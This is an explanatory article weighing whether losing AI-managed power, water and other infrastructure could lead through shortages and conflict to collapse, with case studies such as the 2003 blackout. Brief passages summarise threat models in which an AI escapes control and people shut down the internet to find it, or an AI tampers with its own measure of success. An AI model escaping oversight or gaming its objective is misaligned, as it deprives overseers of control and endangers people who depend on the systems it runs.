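# Could losing AI-managed infrastructure lead to shortages, conflict and the collapse of civilisation?

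## What is the scenario, and who has proposed it?

No modern society can go for long without its critical infrastructure, which consists of power, water, fuel, communications, transport, payments and food supply. Computers have controlled large parts of this infrastructure for decades, and some operators now let artificial intelligence (AI) make decisions that staff or simpler programs used to make. Several writers on catastrophic risk have asked what would happen if a society handed many more of these decisions to AI, forgot how to run the systems without it, and then lost it.

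The worst case proposed is the collapse of civilisation. In this scenario, people cannot take the work back from AI fast enough, stores of food and fuel run out, people fight over what is left, and governments and economies fail. Nobody has observed such an event. There is a line of argument that goes back to a 1909 short story, and a good deal of evidence about smaller failures in systems that AI did not run.

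### The five steps

The scenario is a chain, and each step in it presupposes the ones before:

1. Loss of automated control. The software that balances a power grid, doses a water supply or routes freight stops, or works so badly that people have to disconnect it.
2. Failure to replace it in time. Staff cannot run the systems by hand, and engineers cannot restart or rebuild the software soon enough.
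3. Stock depletion. Households, shops, hospitals and depots use up their food, fuel and medicine faster than anyone refills them.
4. Conflict. People fight over the remainder, as looters, as armed groups or as states.
5. Lasting collapse. A wide area suffers a rapid and large loss of population, government or economic complexity, and the loss persists.

AI-managed infrastructure is critical infrastructure in which learned models make or carry out operating decisions, rather than only advising staff. A learned model is a program whose behaviour is derived from data, whereas conventional automation follows fixed rules that engineers wrote, such as the rule by which a relay disconnects an overloaded line. This difference affects whether people can take over, because engineers can read fixed rules and, with enough staff, carry them out, but a learned model has no written rules for them to follow.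 Manual fallback is the engineering term for running a system by human decision and hand operation after its automation has stopped.

Whether people can restore a service in time depends on how long the repair takes and how long stores last. A week without pumped water does little harm to a town with two weeks' supply in its tanks, but is deadly for a town with one day's supply.

Stock depletion differs from resource exhaustion, which is the long-term using up of soils, forests, ores or fuels in the ground. A city can run out of diesel while the oil fields that supply it are nearly full, because the pumps, the tankers or the payment system have stopped. Depletion can take days and be reversed by reopening a road, whereas exhaustion usually takes decades or longer and can't be reversed by repairing infrastructure. The scenario requires only depletion, so the example of a society that ruined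 its soil is poor evidence for it.

### What could take the automation away

Four kinds of event could start the chain, and they leave people in very different positions the next morning.

The most familiar way to lose an AI system that manages infrastructure is a fault. A bad update, a failed server or a situation unlike anything in the training data stops the system or makes it useless. Nobody is working against the repair, and engineers can often return to the previous version.

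Infrastructure could also be lost to a deliberate attack, and an attacker may strike again or target the backups first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, describe how hackers could make digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. They also expect rival states to sabotage one another's projects to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks), by cyberattack or by strikes on data centres, so that none of them gains a monopoly of power. A water company would suffer from such an attack only if its software ran in the same data centres or depended on the same models.

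In a deliberate shutdown, people turn off the AI because they no longer trust it. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, suppose that people searching for an escaped AI might shut down the internet or turn off electricity worldwide. In a less drastic shutdown, those in charge can choose the time and warn hospitals beforehand. But they do not want to restore the old system, so people have to run the infrastructure manually until someone builds a substitute.

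An AI may also stop working without anyone attacking it or shutting it down. This overlaps with ordinary faults, since Turchin and Denkenberger count bugs among the possible causes, but the two differ mostly in scope. An ordinary fault typically disables one part of one system, while the halt of an AI that controls many systems would disable them all at once, perhaps when no living person knows how to restart it.

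### A story and a manifesto

E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* describes the whole scenario, with a machine that stops by itself. It appeared in *The Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909, according to the *Wired* article *Nov. 1, 1909*. In the story, people all over the globe live alone in small underground rooms, and a single Machine supplies their food, air, light, medicine and conversation.

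The decline begins before anything breaks, when the authorities abolish respirators, the breathing gear that let people visit the surface, and hardly anyone objects. Workers become more specialised until nobody alive understands the Machine as a whole. Then small defects appear: spoiled music, mouldy fruit, bath water that stinks. People complain at first, then stop noticing. One day the beds fail to appear, in every country at once, and the committee in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Officials ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to study the central power station, which is in France. Communications fail worldwide without warning, then light and air, and the people in the tunnels die, while a few outcasts on the surface survive.

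Forster's story is still a good account of why people might fail to replace a machine in time. Its characters have thrown away the equipment for living without it, divided up the knowledge of how it works, put the vital machinery on the far side of the world and let the repair system decay. The later steps of the scenario fit the story less well. Crowds fight around the bells that used to summon trains, but they die from lack of air. No stores run down over weeks, and the fighting doesn't affect the outcome. Forster was also free to invent a world with no spare parts and no second machine.

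The best-known statement of the dependence argument came from Theodore Kaczynski, the murderer known as the Unabomber. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, read it in 1998 in a preprint of Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which doesn't name Kaczynski as the writer until the page after the passage. Joy (2000) reprinted the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in *Wired*.

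Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. People hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, though nobody votes to give them power and they do not seize it. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for any human to make intelligently. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

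Joy, whose friend had been gravely injured by one of Kaczynski's bombs, called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. But Joy saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage and felt obliged to confront it. The essay then turns to a different fear, that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might copy themselves out of control.

The word "suicide" implies that attempts to replace the machines would fail, stores would be empty and people would die en masse, but Kaczynski offers no evidence for any of this. He presents collapse as the threat that keeps people from taking back control, and does not predict here that the machines will stop. If people could get through a shutdown, his argument that they would be powerless is weaker.

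### The academic versions

Turchin and Denkenberger sort several dozen imagined AI catastrophes by how powerful the AI is, and infrastructure fails at both ends of their scale.

Turchin and Denkenberger's low-end scenario involves computer viruses with some narrow AI, which can adapt to many kinds of hardware and trick people into installing them. They argue that power generation, transport and food production are losing the ability to run without computers. If the trend continues, switching off the computers will leave people without food, heating and medication. Nuclear plants, stores of spent fuel and dams would become dangerous without maintenance. Turchin and Denkenberger compare civilisation to an animal, which a very small intervention can kill down to its last cell. They think an extinction-level disaster would require many viruses to strike together or one to reach almost every computer,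 and that a virus confined to one kind of target would not be enough.

The direction of the trend is plausible. The comparison with an animal is much weaker, because human survivors, unlike the cells of a dead animal, can regroup, dig a well or walk to the next town. The passage also gives no figures for how long stores last or how long repairs take, and the outcome depends on both. It cites two earlier works on the danger of famine. Denkenberger co-wrote one of them, *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, and its title suggests that even people who warn of famine don't consider it inevitable.

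The most extreme version involves what philosophers call a singleton, in this case a single AI that has in effect become the government of the world. If it halts, every system under its control stops, including critical infrastructure. It could halt for many reasons. A decaying atom could flip one bit in a crucial piece of memory. The AI could add a bug while rewriting its own code, or lose control of its surroundings while it restarts to install a new version. Parts of it could come into conflict. It could also tamper with its own measure of success and lose interest in the outside world, finish its task, or conclude that its goals are arbitrary.

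Turchin and Denkenberger also conclude from Alan Turing's halting problem that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt. This goes too far, because Turing proved only that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, and they can keep a second controller ready even if they can't predict a halt. The paper mentions remedies of this kind, such as a "safe mode" and a less centralised design, though decentralisation might raise the risk of war between AIs.

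The purest form of the scenario, in which one AI runs the world and then stops, comes from two researchers who consider it improbable and included it because others had neglected it. They expect AI risk to peak between the first self-improving AI and the point when one AI or a group of AIs gains global power, and then to fall. They say late-stage halting "seems to be a low-probability event", but give no numerical estimate.

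Recent writers have returned to the idea of dependence on machines, rather than rule by one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a competitive process in which firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that do not. Once AI sets the pace of business, only more AI can keep up, and its work expands from emails to whole departments and supply chains. This leads to what they call "irreversible entanglement", in which nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse, people have lost the skills to take over, and shutting the AI off would do more damage each year. They compare this to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm.

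This adds an economic mechanism to Kaczynski's argument and again concludes that people lose control, while the collapse remains hypothetical. The mechanism improves the argument because it explains why sensible managers might each take a step that none of them would choose for society as a whole. The grid comparison is less helpful than it seems, because although grid failures do great harm, crews get the grids running again.

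In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how infrastructure could fail people while AI systems keep running. In their more extreme case, AI does most of the work and controls most of the spending, businesses depend less and less on human customers, and the economy becomes so well suited to AI activity that it no longer maintains the infrastructure and supply chains people need to survive. Prices would rise first, and unevenly, for necessities that use a lot of land, energy or raw materials, until some became effectively unavailable. Kulveit and colleagues observe that past societies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they could not run without people. An economy staffed by machines would not have that limit, so it could keep growing while people went hungry.

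This scenario has little in common with the halting scenario except that people go hungry in both, though readers sometimes treat them as the same. A team that can run the waterworks by hand can't help people who lack water because machines have outbid them for it. Experience with blackouts therefore provides almost no evidence for or against this kind of neglect.

### Evidence for every step

In the most recent and most cautious treatment, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki propose a rule for judging such scenarios: "Each step requires its own evidence." This means separate evidence for what could start the failure, which connections would spread it, what would hold it back, how it would affect the surviving people and institutions, and what would make restoration permanently impossible. A study showing that failures can spread from one network to another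 is evidence only about the connections. It does not show that anyone would starve, and even proof that many would starve would not show that their institutions would never return.

They define civilisational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain contemporary global civilisation. They set no numerical threshold, and add that a society that has not recovered by some date may still do so later. By this definition, a month-long blackout that killed thousands of people in one country would be a terrible disaster but not a collapse.

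Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish two ways several services can fail at about the same time. In a cascade, one failure causes the next, as when a power cut shuts down telephone masts. In a common-cause failure, several systems go down because they share a weakness. For example, one faulty update could stop the software of both the power company and the telephone company on the same morning. Both kinds of failure can happen together, but two services failing at once does not establish that one brought down the other.

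They partly agree with Hendrycks and colleagues about dependence. An organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch an AI off, yet be unable to manage without it because it has no replacement. They deny that this outcome is inevitable. Independent backup systems, staff who have kept their skills and rehearsed changeover procedures all make a shutdown less disruptive. One can then check whether dependence is reversible at each waterworks.

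### The chain as a product of probabilities

The rule about evidence has a simple mathematical counterpart. Write L for loss of automated control, N for no replacement in time, S for stocks running out, F for fighting and C for lasting collapse, and read the upright bar as "given". The probability that all five happen is then

P(L) × P(N | L) × P(S | L, N) × P(F | L, N, S) × P(C | L, N, S, F)

Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same multiplication rule to two events. They multiply the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe by the probability that such a catastrophe ends in a permanent loss. They stress that the rule does not assume the events are independent. It is exact as long as each probability is conditional on everything before it.

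Suppose, purely for illustration, that over some period the five factors are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Their product is 0.012, or 1.2%. If regular training in manual operation cut the chance that operators fail to replace the automation from 0.5 to 0.02, the product would fall to 0.048%, which is 25 times lower. With that factor at 0.02, the product could not exceed 2% even if the other four were all 1. Someone who thinks the scenario is likely therefore has to defend a high value for all five factors, because one reliably low factor is enough to make it unlikely.

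Multiplying probabilities can also make the risk look too low. Anyone can get a total below 3% by splitting the scenario into ten steps and giving each a generous-looking probability of 0.7, without learning anything about the risk. The product also covers only one path to collapse. Fear may start the fighting before supplies run out, and a state may fail without any fighting if enough of its people die or stop coming to work. The total risk of collapse after an outage has to include those routes.

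A shared cause is the more serious problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of losses of automated control come from ordinary faults at a single operator, and the other 10% come from a flaw in one AI model that the grid, the telephones and the fuel distributors all rely on.

| Step, given that the earlier ones have happened | Ordinary fault (90% of cases) | Shared cause (10% of cases) | Weighted average |
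|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement in time | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| Stocks run out | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| Fighting | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Lasting collapse | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.085 |
| Product of the column | 0.000025 | 0.128 | 0.00025 |

An analyst who estimates each step separately, across all kinds of outage, gets the figures in the right-hand column and concludes that a loss of control leads to collapse about once in 4,000 cases. The correct figure is the weighted average of the two products, 0.9 × 0.000025 + 0.1 × 0.128, which is about 0.0128, or once in 78 cases, some fifty times higher.

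The gap arises because each failure is also evidence of what kind of event is under way. At the start, the chance that the cause is the shared flaw is 10%. Once people have failed to replace the automation, it is 64%, because ordinary faults seldom get that far. The chance that stocks will run out is therefore about 55%, rather than the 17% calculated from the average. The probabilities of the links rise together because the flaw that stopped the grid has also cut off the telephones that repair crews need and halted the tankers that would have refilled the depots. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that the number of safeguards matters less than what they all depend on.

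This limits how much reassurance anyone can take from past outages. Most recorded outages are ordinary faults, and crews repair most of them quickly. Data from thousands of such cases would make the estimates in the ordinary column precise but leave those in the shared-cause column almost as uncertain as before.

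## How much essential infrastructure does AI run today?

Machine-learning models control little of the critical infrastructure in rich countries, although computers control nearly all of it. Utilities mostly use these models to predict such things as tomorrow's demand for electricity or which transformer will fail next, and sometimes to recommend an action to staff. Conventional automation still opens the valves and trips the circuit breakers. There are exceptions, probably a growing number, and regulators have only begun to count them. In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission moved to require utilities to report on their AI operations twice a year. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes the rule as one of the first of its kind in the United States.

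The collapse scenario depends on how much authority models have. Some only produce forecasts, and others recommend actions that a person accepts or rejects. Infrastructure is AI-managed only where models send commands themselves, without waiting for approval.

### Losing a forecast, losing a controller

Suppose a grid operator expects demand to peak at 60 gigawatts tomorrow, and its forecasting model is usually right to within 2%. The operator pays for 1.2 gigawatts of spare generation to cover the error. One morning the model fails, and staff go back to an older method that is right to within 4%. They now need 2.4 gigawatts of spare generation. That is expensive, but customers notice nothing. (The figures are invented.)

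If a learned model sent power stations their orders and then stopped, the stations would stay at their last setting while demand changed. Unless something else took over, the grid would drift out of balance until protective relays started disconnecting customers. Staff might have minutes to respond, compared with most of a day after losing a forecast.

The boundary between advising and acting is less clear in practice. Staff who approve every recommendation without checking it have in effect let the model act. A forecast can also feed straight into a conventional program that acts on it. A wrong forecast may then be worse than a missing one, because people notice when a forecast is missing but may not notice that a plausible forecast of electricity demand is 10% too low until they need the power stations they left switched off.

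Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI designed for the kinds of uncertainty found in its data struggles with cascading failures and crises that go beyond its training assumptions. They favour "bounded autonomy", which limits what the AI may do alone. If they are right, an operator is more likely to lose the model during an emergency than under normal conditions, and estimates of that risk based on normal conditions will be too low.

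### Where AI sits in a control system

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries, covers industrial control systems layer by layer. It uses the Purdue model, a standard scheme that runs from the sensors on a pipe up to the computers in head office.

| Layer | Equipment | Example uses of AI |
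|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Data from the devices trains models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small ready-trained models spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems for one process | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervisory systems for a whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
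| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents help with office work; other models look for intruders |

The list mixes established uses with potential ones, so it makes AI look more widespread than it is. Even so, most entries are forecasts, alerts and advice. The examples closest to direct control of physical equipment are in layer 1, where small models run inside the controller. Language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are typically used in the office layers.

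A headline about the share of utilities that "use AI" means little unless readers know what its writer counted as AI. CISA and its partners include some fixed-rule programs, such as ladder logic, the simple switching rules inside many pump controllers. By that definition, AI has run waterworks for decades.

Engineers haven't settled which uses of AI are acceptable in industrial control systems. In a briefing on critical infrastructure, the International Society of Automation (2025), a professional body, proposed "bright-line criteria" for deciding this.

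### Power grids

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) balances supply and demand for about 90% of the state's electricity use, with some 1,250 generating units and more than 27 million customers. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) named two machine-learning tools in use that August. One forecasts how much charge batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, and the other flags odd jumps in market prices. ERCOT saw promise in software that would recommend actions to its operators in real time. But it warned that language models are less reliable in critical applications because they are probabilistic, and that engineers hesitate to trust recommendations they cannot trace.

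Rod Walton (2026) reported in *Machine Learning Curves* that by December 2026 ERCOT was working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new grid connections. A connection study checks whether a new factory or data centre can join the grid without overloading it. If the model broke, new customers would wait longer to connect, but existing customers would keep their power.

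Other named deployments also give AI limited authority. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, has partnered with Google on AI-driven forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) reports that utilities use AI for inspecting facilities, modelling outages and customer service. The US Department of Energy wants AI to do more, and its Genesis Mission is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), though funding doesn't mean the tools work yet.

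Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, found that uneven or unauditable outputs were limiting utilities' use of AI beyond forecasting and ranking maintenance jobs. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done or why. A utility that can't trace a system's actions would be reckless to give it control of a substation.

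Some AI systems may be closer to running infrastructure than this suggests. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* lists real-time load management and "multi-agent" decision-support tools among the uses of AI in infrastructure. But "load management" could mean anything from a chart on an operator's screen to a program that switches equipment.

Conventional automation handles the fastest and most dangerous work. Governors on turbines let in more steam or water within seconds when the grid's frequency drops. Relays disconnect overloaded lines. Dispatch programs solve equations that engineers wrote to choose which stations should run. None of this needs a learned model. In *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), Mark Robens of Siemens Energy, which sells control systems for power stations, says that AI in power plants depends on trusted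 control. Although Robens has a commercial reason to think so, he is right, because a plant can run without AI but not without sound controls.

### Water and transport

Water companies appear to be more cautious. Andy Bochman of West Yost, a water engineering firm, concluded after a 2026 conference on AI and cybersecurity that only the "very best-resourced utilities" should even consider experimenting with AI agents in or near their operations. An AI agent is a program that takes actions as well as answering questions. In *AI Guardrails #4*, Bochman worries about attackers, but also about the models' own errors, such as inventing facts or losing accuracy as conditions change. This is one specialist's advice, not a survey, but it suggests that water companies don't generally let agents run their pumps yet.

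In a typical waterworks, a simple controller starts a pump when the water in a tank falls below a set level, and adds chlorine in proportion to the flow. The United States has about 170,000 separate drinking-water and wastewater systems, with no national or regional control room, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Sewer Systems Are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks*. This separation protects the country as a whole, because an attacker has to break into the systems one at a time.

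The most visible case of AI acting alone in transport is Waymo's driverless taxis, which carry passengers in several American cities. If they all stopped, they would block some streets and strand their passengers, but the cities could function without them. Elsewhere in transport, AI seems to be used mostly for prediction and coordination. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* mentions systems that predict disruptions and coordinate traffic flows. On railways, the equipment that keeps two trains off the same stretch of track uses fixed logic rather than AI.

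### Communications, payments and food

Communications companies are under pressure to let AI act on its own because it responds faster than people. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* says security teams use it to detect intrusions "at machine speed", and requiring a person to approve every response would lose that speed. McKinsey's *Stable, secure, and scalable* describes "zero-touch recovery", in which computer systems repair common faults themselves and people handle only new ones. McKinsey is a consultancy describing where it thinks its clients should go, so this is better evidence of where the industry is heading than of what it does now. The routers beneath these systems still forward traffic by published rules.

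AI already acts on an enormous scale in payments. A bank's fraud model can decline a card payment in a fraction of a second, before any employee sees it. If the bank lost the model, it could keep processing payments under cruder rules, such as refusing unusually large purchases abroad, and accept more fraud for a while. Payments depend on the conventional software that keeps the accounts and moves money between banks.

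Supermarket chains use software to forecast sales, and many let it place the orders. If the forecast is lost, a manager can repeat last week's order, though some food will be wasted and some shelves will be empty. Thermostats control the temperature in cold stores, and people drive nearly all the lorries. The food supply is probably more exposed to AI indirectly, through the power, telephones and payments it relies on.

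The effect of losing an AI system depends on how much authority it has and on what could replace it. A bank's fraud model has complete authority over a decision, but the bank can make that decision in other ways. A learned controller for a city's main pumps could have the same authority, and the only substitute would be staff who know the pumps.

### The Carnegie diagnosis

On 3 December 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published the paper *Load-Bearing*, which gives AI a larger role than most of these deployments suggest. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) spent a year studying how AI and critical infrastructure affect each other. They conclude that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that companies are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks.

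They argue that infrastructure companies increasingly rely on AI for their core operations. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would deepen that reliance and leave people fewer chances to step in at the time or reverse course later. The dependence is also mutual, they say, because AI needs power, water and telecommunications, and the companies that supply these increasingly need AI.

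They compare the present to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, leading to a struggle with cyberattacks that continues today. They argue that the stakes are higher this time. An AI failure at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, but if a utility's AI-enabled control system fails, it might cut off power or water.

The AI that ERCOT had in use in August 2025 was not essential, since Texas would keep its lights on without a price-anomaly detector. But utilities may be heading towards AI that is. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state's regulators cited a risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on AI. The comparison with the internet also supports Pendleton and colleagues on timing. Utilities in 1995 did not intend to become vulnerable to foreign hackers. They added connections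 because each one was convenient, and removing them all afterwards was impractical.

The claim about people is harder to assess. A control room can have fewer staff without those who remain forgetting how to operate it, although cutting staff may lead to that loss of skill. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually, a long-standing danger in other automated work.

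### The loop at one substation

Data centres are making AI and the power grid more dependent on each other. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a 2024 McKinsey projection that data centres' global power demand could rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030, with AI accounting for around 70% of capacity. Utilities are turning to AI to cope with the added demand. Portland General Electric in Oregon, for example, has invested in what Utility Dive calls AI-powered flexibility, to connect data centres sooner.

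Flexibility here means that a customer uses less power at the busiest times. Take an imaginary substation that can deliver 500 megawatts. Nearby homes and shops draw 300 megawatts at most hours but 420 on the coldest winter evenings. A new data centre would need another 150. The substation could supply everyone for most of the year, but on those few evenings the total would reach 570 megawatts, 70 more than it can deliver. The utility could spend years building a bigger substation, or it could connect the data centre now, use a machine-learning model to predict those evenings, and order the data centre to cut its use to 80 megawatts when they come.

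Now the model fails on a cold evening and no order goes out. The load climbs to 570 megawatts, and if nobody notices, a relay disconnects the overloaded equipment. The neighbourhood loses power, and so does the data centre once its backup generators run out of fuel. If the data centre hosts the utility's forecasting model, the utility can't use it to plan for the next evening. The utility could also lose the model if the water that cools the computers ran out, or if the telephone lines that carry meter readings failed.

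The utility can break this loop with a simple rule that the data centre drops to 80 megawatts from five until nine on winter evenings if no order arrives. Then, if the model fails, the data centre loses some computing but the neighbourhood is unaffected. Without the rule, the utility is using a forecasting tool as a controller, possibly without anyone having decided to.

AI currently depends on the power grid far more than the grid depends on AI. AI stops within hours or days of losing power, or sooner if backup generators fail to start. Losing AI would disrupt most grids much less, because they use it mainly to forecast and plan. This mutual dependence becomes dangerous as utilities connect customers they can serve safely only while the software works.

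### Shared clouds and shared models

When thousands of companies use the same AI model over the internet, one failure can affect all of them at once, unlike the failure of a model built into a single pump controller. A few providers dominate the market for these shared models.

On 3 September 2026, three of the largest AI services in the United States had overlapping outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives each company's account. OpenAI reported a routing error that kept some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time. A fix about half an hour later restored access, but errors then rose again. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem for failures across several Claude models; these ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted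 compute partners" (other companies that use its machines). Grok was down for three hours and 37 minutes, the longest confirmed failure of the three, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. All three companies had restored service by 10:07.

AI outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to fail together, as Walker (2026) noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway*. The mention of partners in Memphis suggests that the services may have shared a weakness. Nobody has confirmed this, and the three could have failed separately by coincidence.

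Whatever caused that morning's failures, they are a warning to any company that treats a second AI provider as its backup. Anthropic's failure also affected the interface that other companies' software uses to reach Claude. A telephone company, a haulier and a water utility that had built their operations on these services could have lost them at the same time, in a common-cause failure. A small forecasting model on a utility's own server would have kept working.

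AI services also share a dependence on cloud companies, which rent out computers and storage. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a summary of data from the network-testing firm of that name, attributes a significant portion of AI downtime to cloud failures rather than to the models. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud, in the directory that lets programs find one of its databases, led to more than 315,000 reports of disruption in the United States. Nine days later a fault at Microsoft's cloud led to nearly 96,000, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. These figures count complaints, so they measure how many people noticed the faults but are little evidence of whether anyone lost an essential service.

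Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that one attack on the AI industry could cascade through several other industries. Its case, summarised in SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), rests partly on the concentration of leading AI companies and computing power in the United States. The country's 170,000 water systems are hard to disable together because they are separate, but if thousands of them came to depend on one hosted model, a single attack or bad update could disable them all. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky, one of the Carnegie co-authors, calls for stress tests of the infrastructure that AI itself runs on.

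### Gartner's forecast

In February 2026 the technology consultancy Gartner forecast that by 2028 misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a country belonging to the G20, the group of the world's major economies. ICTbusiness' *AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* reproduces the forecast, which concerns AI that controls physical equipment. Gartner's Wam Voster suggests that a well-meaning engineer, a faulty update script or a misplaced decimal point may cause the shutdown. Voster reasons that modern models are so opaque that even their developers cannot always predict the effect of a small change in settings, and wants authorised operators to have a secure way to override the models.

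Gartner made this forecast in a press release without full methods. It gives no probability and does not define a shutdown.

In replies collected by CybersecAsia, a trade publication, the critics say that vendors' marketing can easily amplify such a prediction and that infrastructure failures rarely begin with AI alone. In 2021, for instance, criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel carrier, and its operators halted the pipeline as a precaution. The critics see more danger in poor management around the AI. Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, points to the automated accounts that programs use to give one another instructions. He argues that if a company manages those accounts badly, a single wrong setting can spread through everything they can access.

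The critics quoted run security companies, so they too have something to sell. Their view is also closer to Gartner's than their tone suggests, since Guccione's single wrong setting is very like Voster's misplaced decimal point. They and Gartner disagree mainly about whether to blame the model or the people who connected it. The critics are right about the missing methods, which are a reason to ignore Gartner's date but not the mechanism it describes. Even if the forecast comes true, we may learn little about collapse, because a power cut that ended the same afternoon could fulfil it.

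## How does one failure spread to other systems?

A failure can spread by cascade, where one system's failure causes the next. Because these failures happen in sequence, somebody could in principle interrupt them. Systems that share a weakness can also fail together from a common cause, even if they aren't connected. Engineers need to know which has happened, because a defence against one may do nothing against the other.

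### Two routes, two remedies

Suppose three identical power lines carry 900 megawatts to a city, 300 each, and each can safely carry 400. If a tree falls on one line, the other two have to carry 450 each, so relays disconnect them to prevent damage and the whole city loses power. Stronger lines would prevent this, and so would a device that cut off 100 megawatts of demand the moment the first line failed, leaving 400 on each of the others.

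Neither measure helps against a common cause. Suppose a waterworks has a pump controller with a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given month, and buys an identical one as a backup. If the two fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But if a tenth of all failures come from a bug in the software that both run, it is about 1 in 1,000. Adding a third identical controller barely changes that figure, because the bug stops all three. A controller of a different make, with different software, would help far more. (The figures are invented, but reliability engineers use this calculation, and they call the shared fraction the beta factor.)

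The clearest recent case of a common cause was on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost their computers on the same morning. None of them had brought down the others, so cutting the links between them would not have prevented the crashes.

### The blackout of August 2003

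On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand, and some parts of the United States did not get power back for four days. The two governments set up the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, whose final report of April 2004 reconstructs the events almost second by second.

Much of the trouble began in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility serving the area around Cleveland and Akron in Ohio. At 14:14 the program that warned operators when equipment changed state stopped working, with no sign of the failure on their screens. GE Energy, which made the software, later found that two processes had tried to change the same data at once and left the program in an endless loop. Unprocessed events piled up until the server running it failed at 14:41. A backup server took over with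 the program still stalled and failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the machines at 15:08, but the alarms still didn't work, and the staff did not ask the operators about them.

Meanwhile the grid was losing lines. Power lines heat up and sag as they carry more current, and FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath some of its own. Three major lines touched trees and disconnected:

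| Time | Line | Load, as a share of its rating |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Chamberlin–Harding | 44% |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% |

None of the three lines was overloaded. All three were vulnerable to the same uncut trees, so this stage was partly a common-cause failure. It also started a cascade, because each line that failed shifted its current to the others, making them sag further.

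FirstEnergy's operators knew almost nothing about this. Their screens showed no alarms, and they tended to discount the odd readings that neighbouring utilities phoned in. The regional coordinator that should have caught the problem was having software trouble too. An analyst there had switched off the automatic trigger for a program that estimates the state of the grid while fixing a fault, and forgot to switch it back on.

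From 15:39, smaller lines around Akron began to fail under the extra load. Then, at 16:05:57, a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line, the last big route into the area from the east. The relay had measured low voltage and high current, which can indicate a short circuit, although the line didn't have one. Power now had to reach northern Ohio by other routes, and lines along those routes overloaded in turn. A huge surge of power flowed the long way round Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario into Michigan. Generators disconnected to prevent damage, which deepened the power shortage. The cascade was over by 16:13. The blackout shut down more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations.

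The operators had an hour and fifty minutes to act but did not know they needed to. After 16:05 the trouble was obvious, but it moved too fast for anyone to stop. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed could have prevented the blackout. The grid eventually lost about 40 times that amount.

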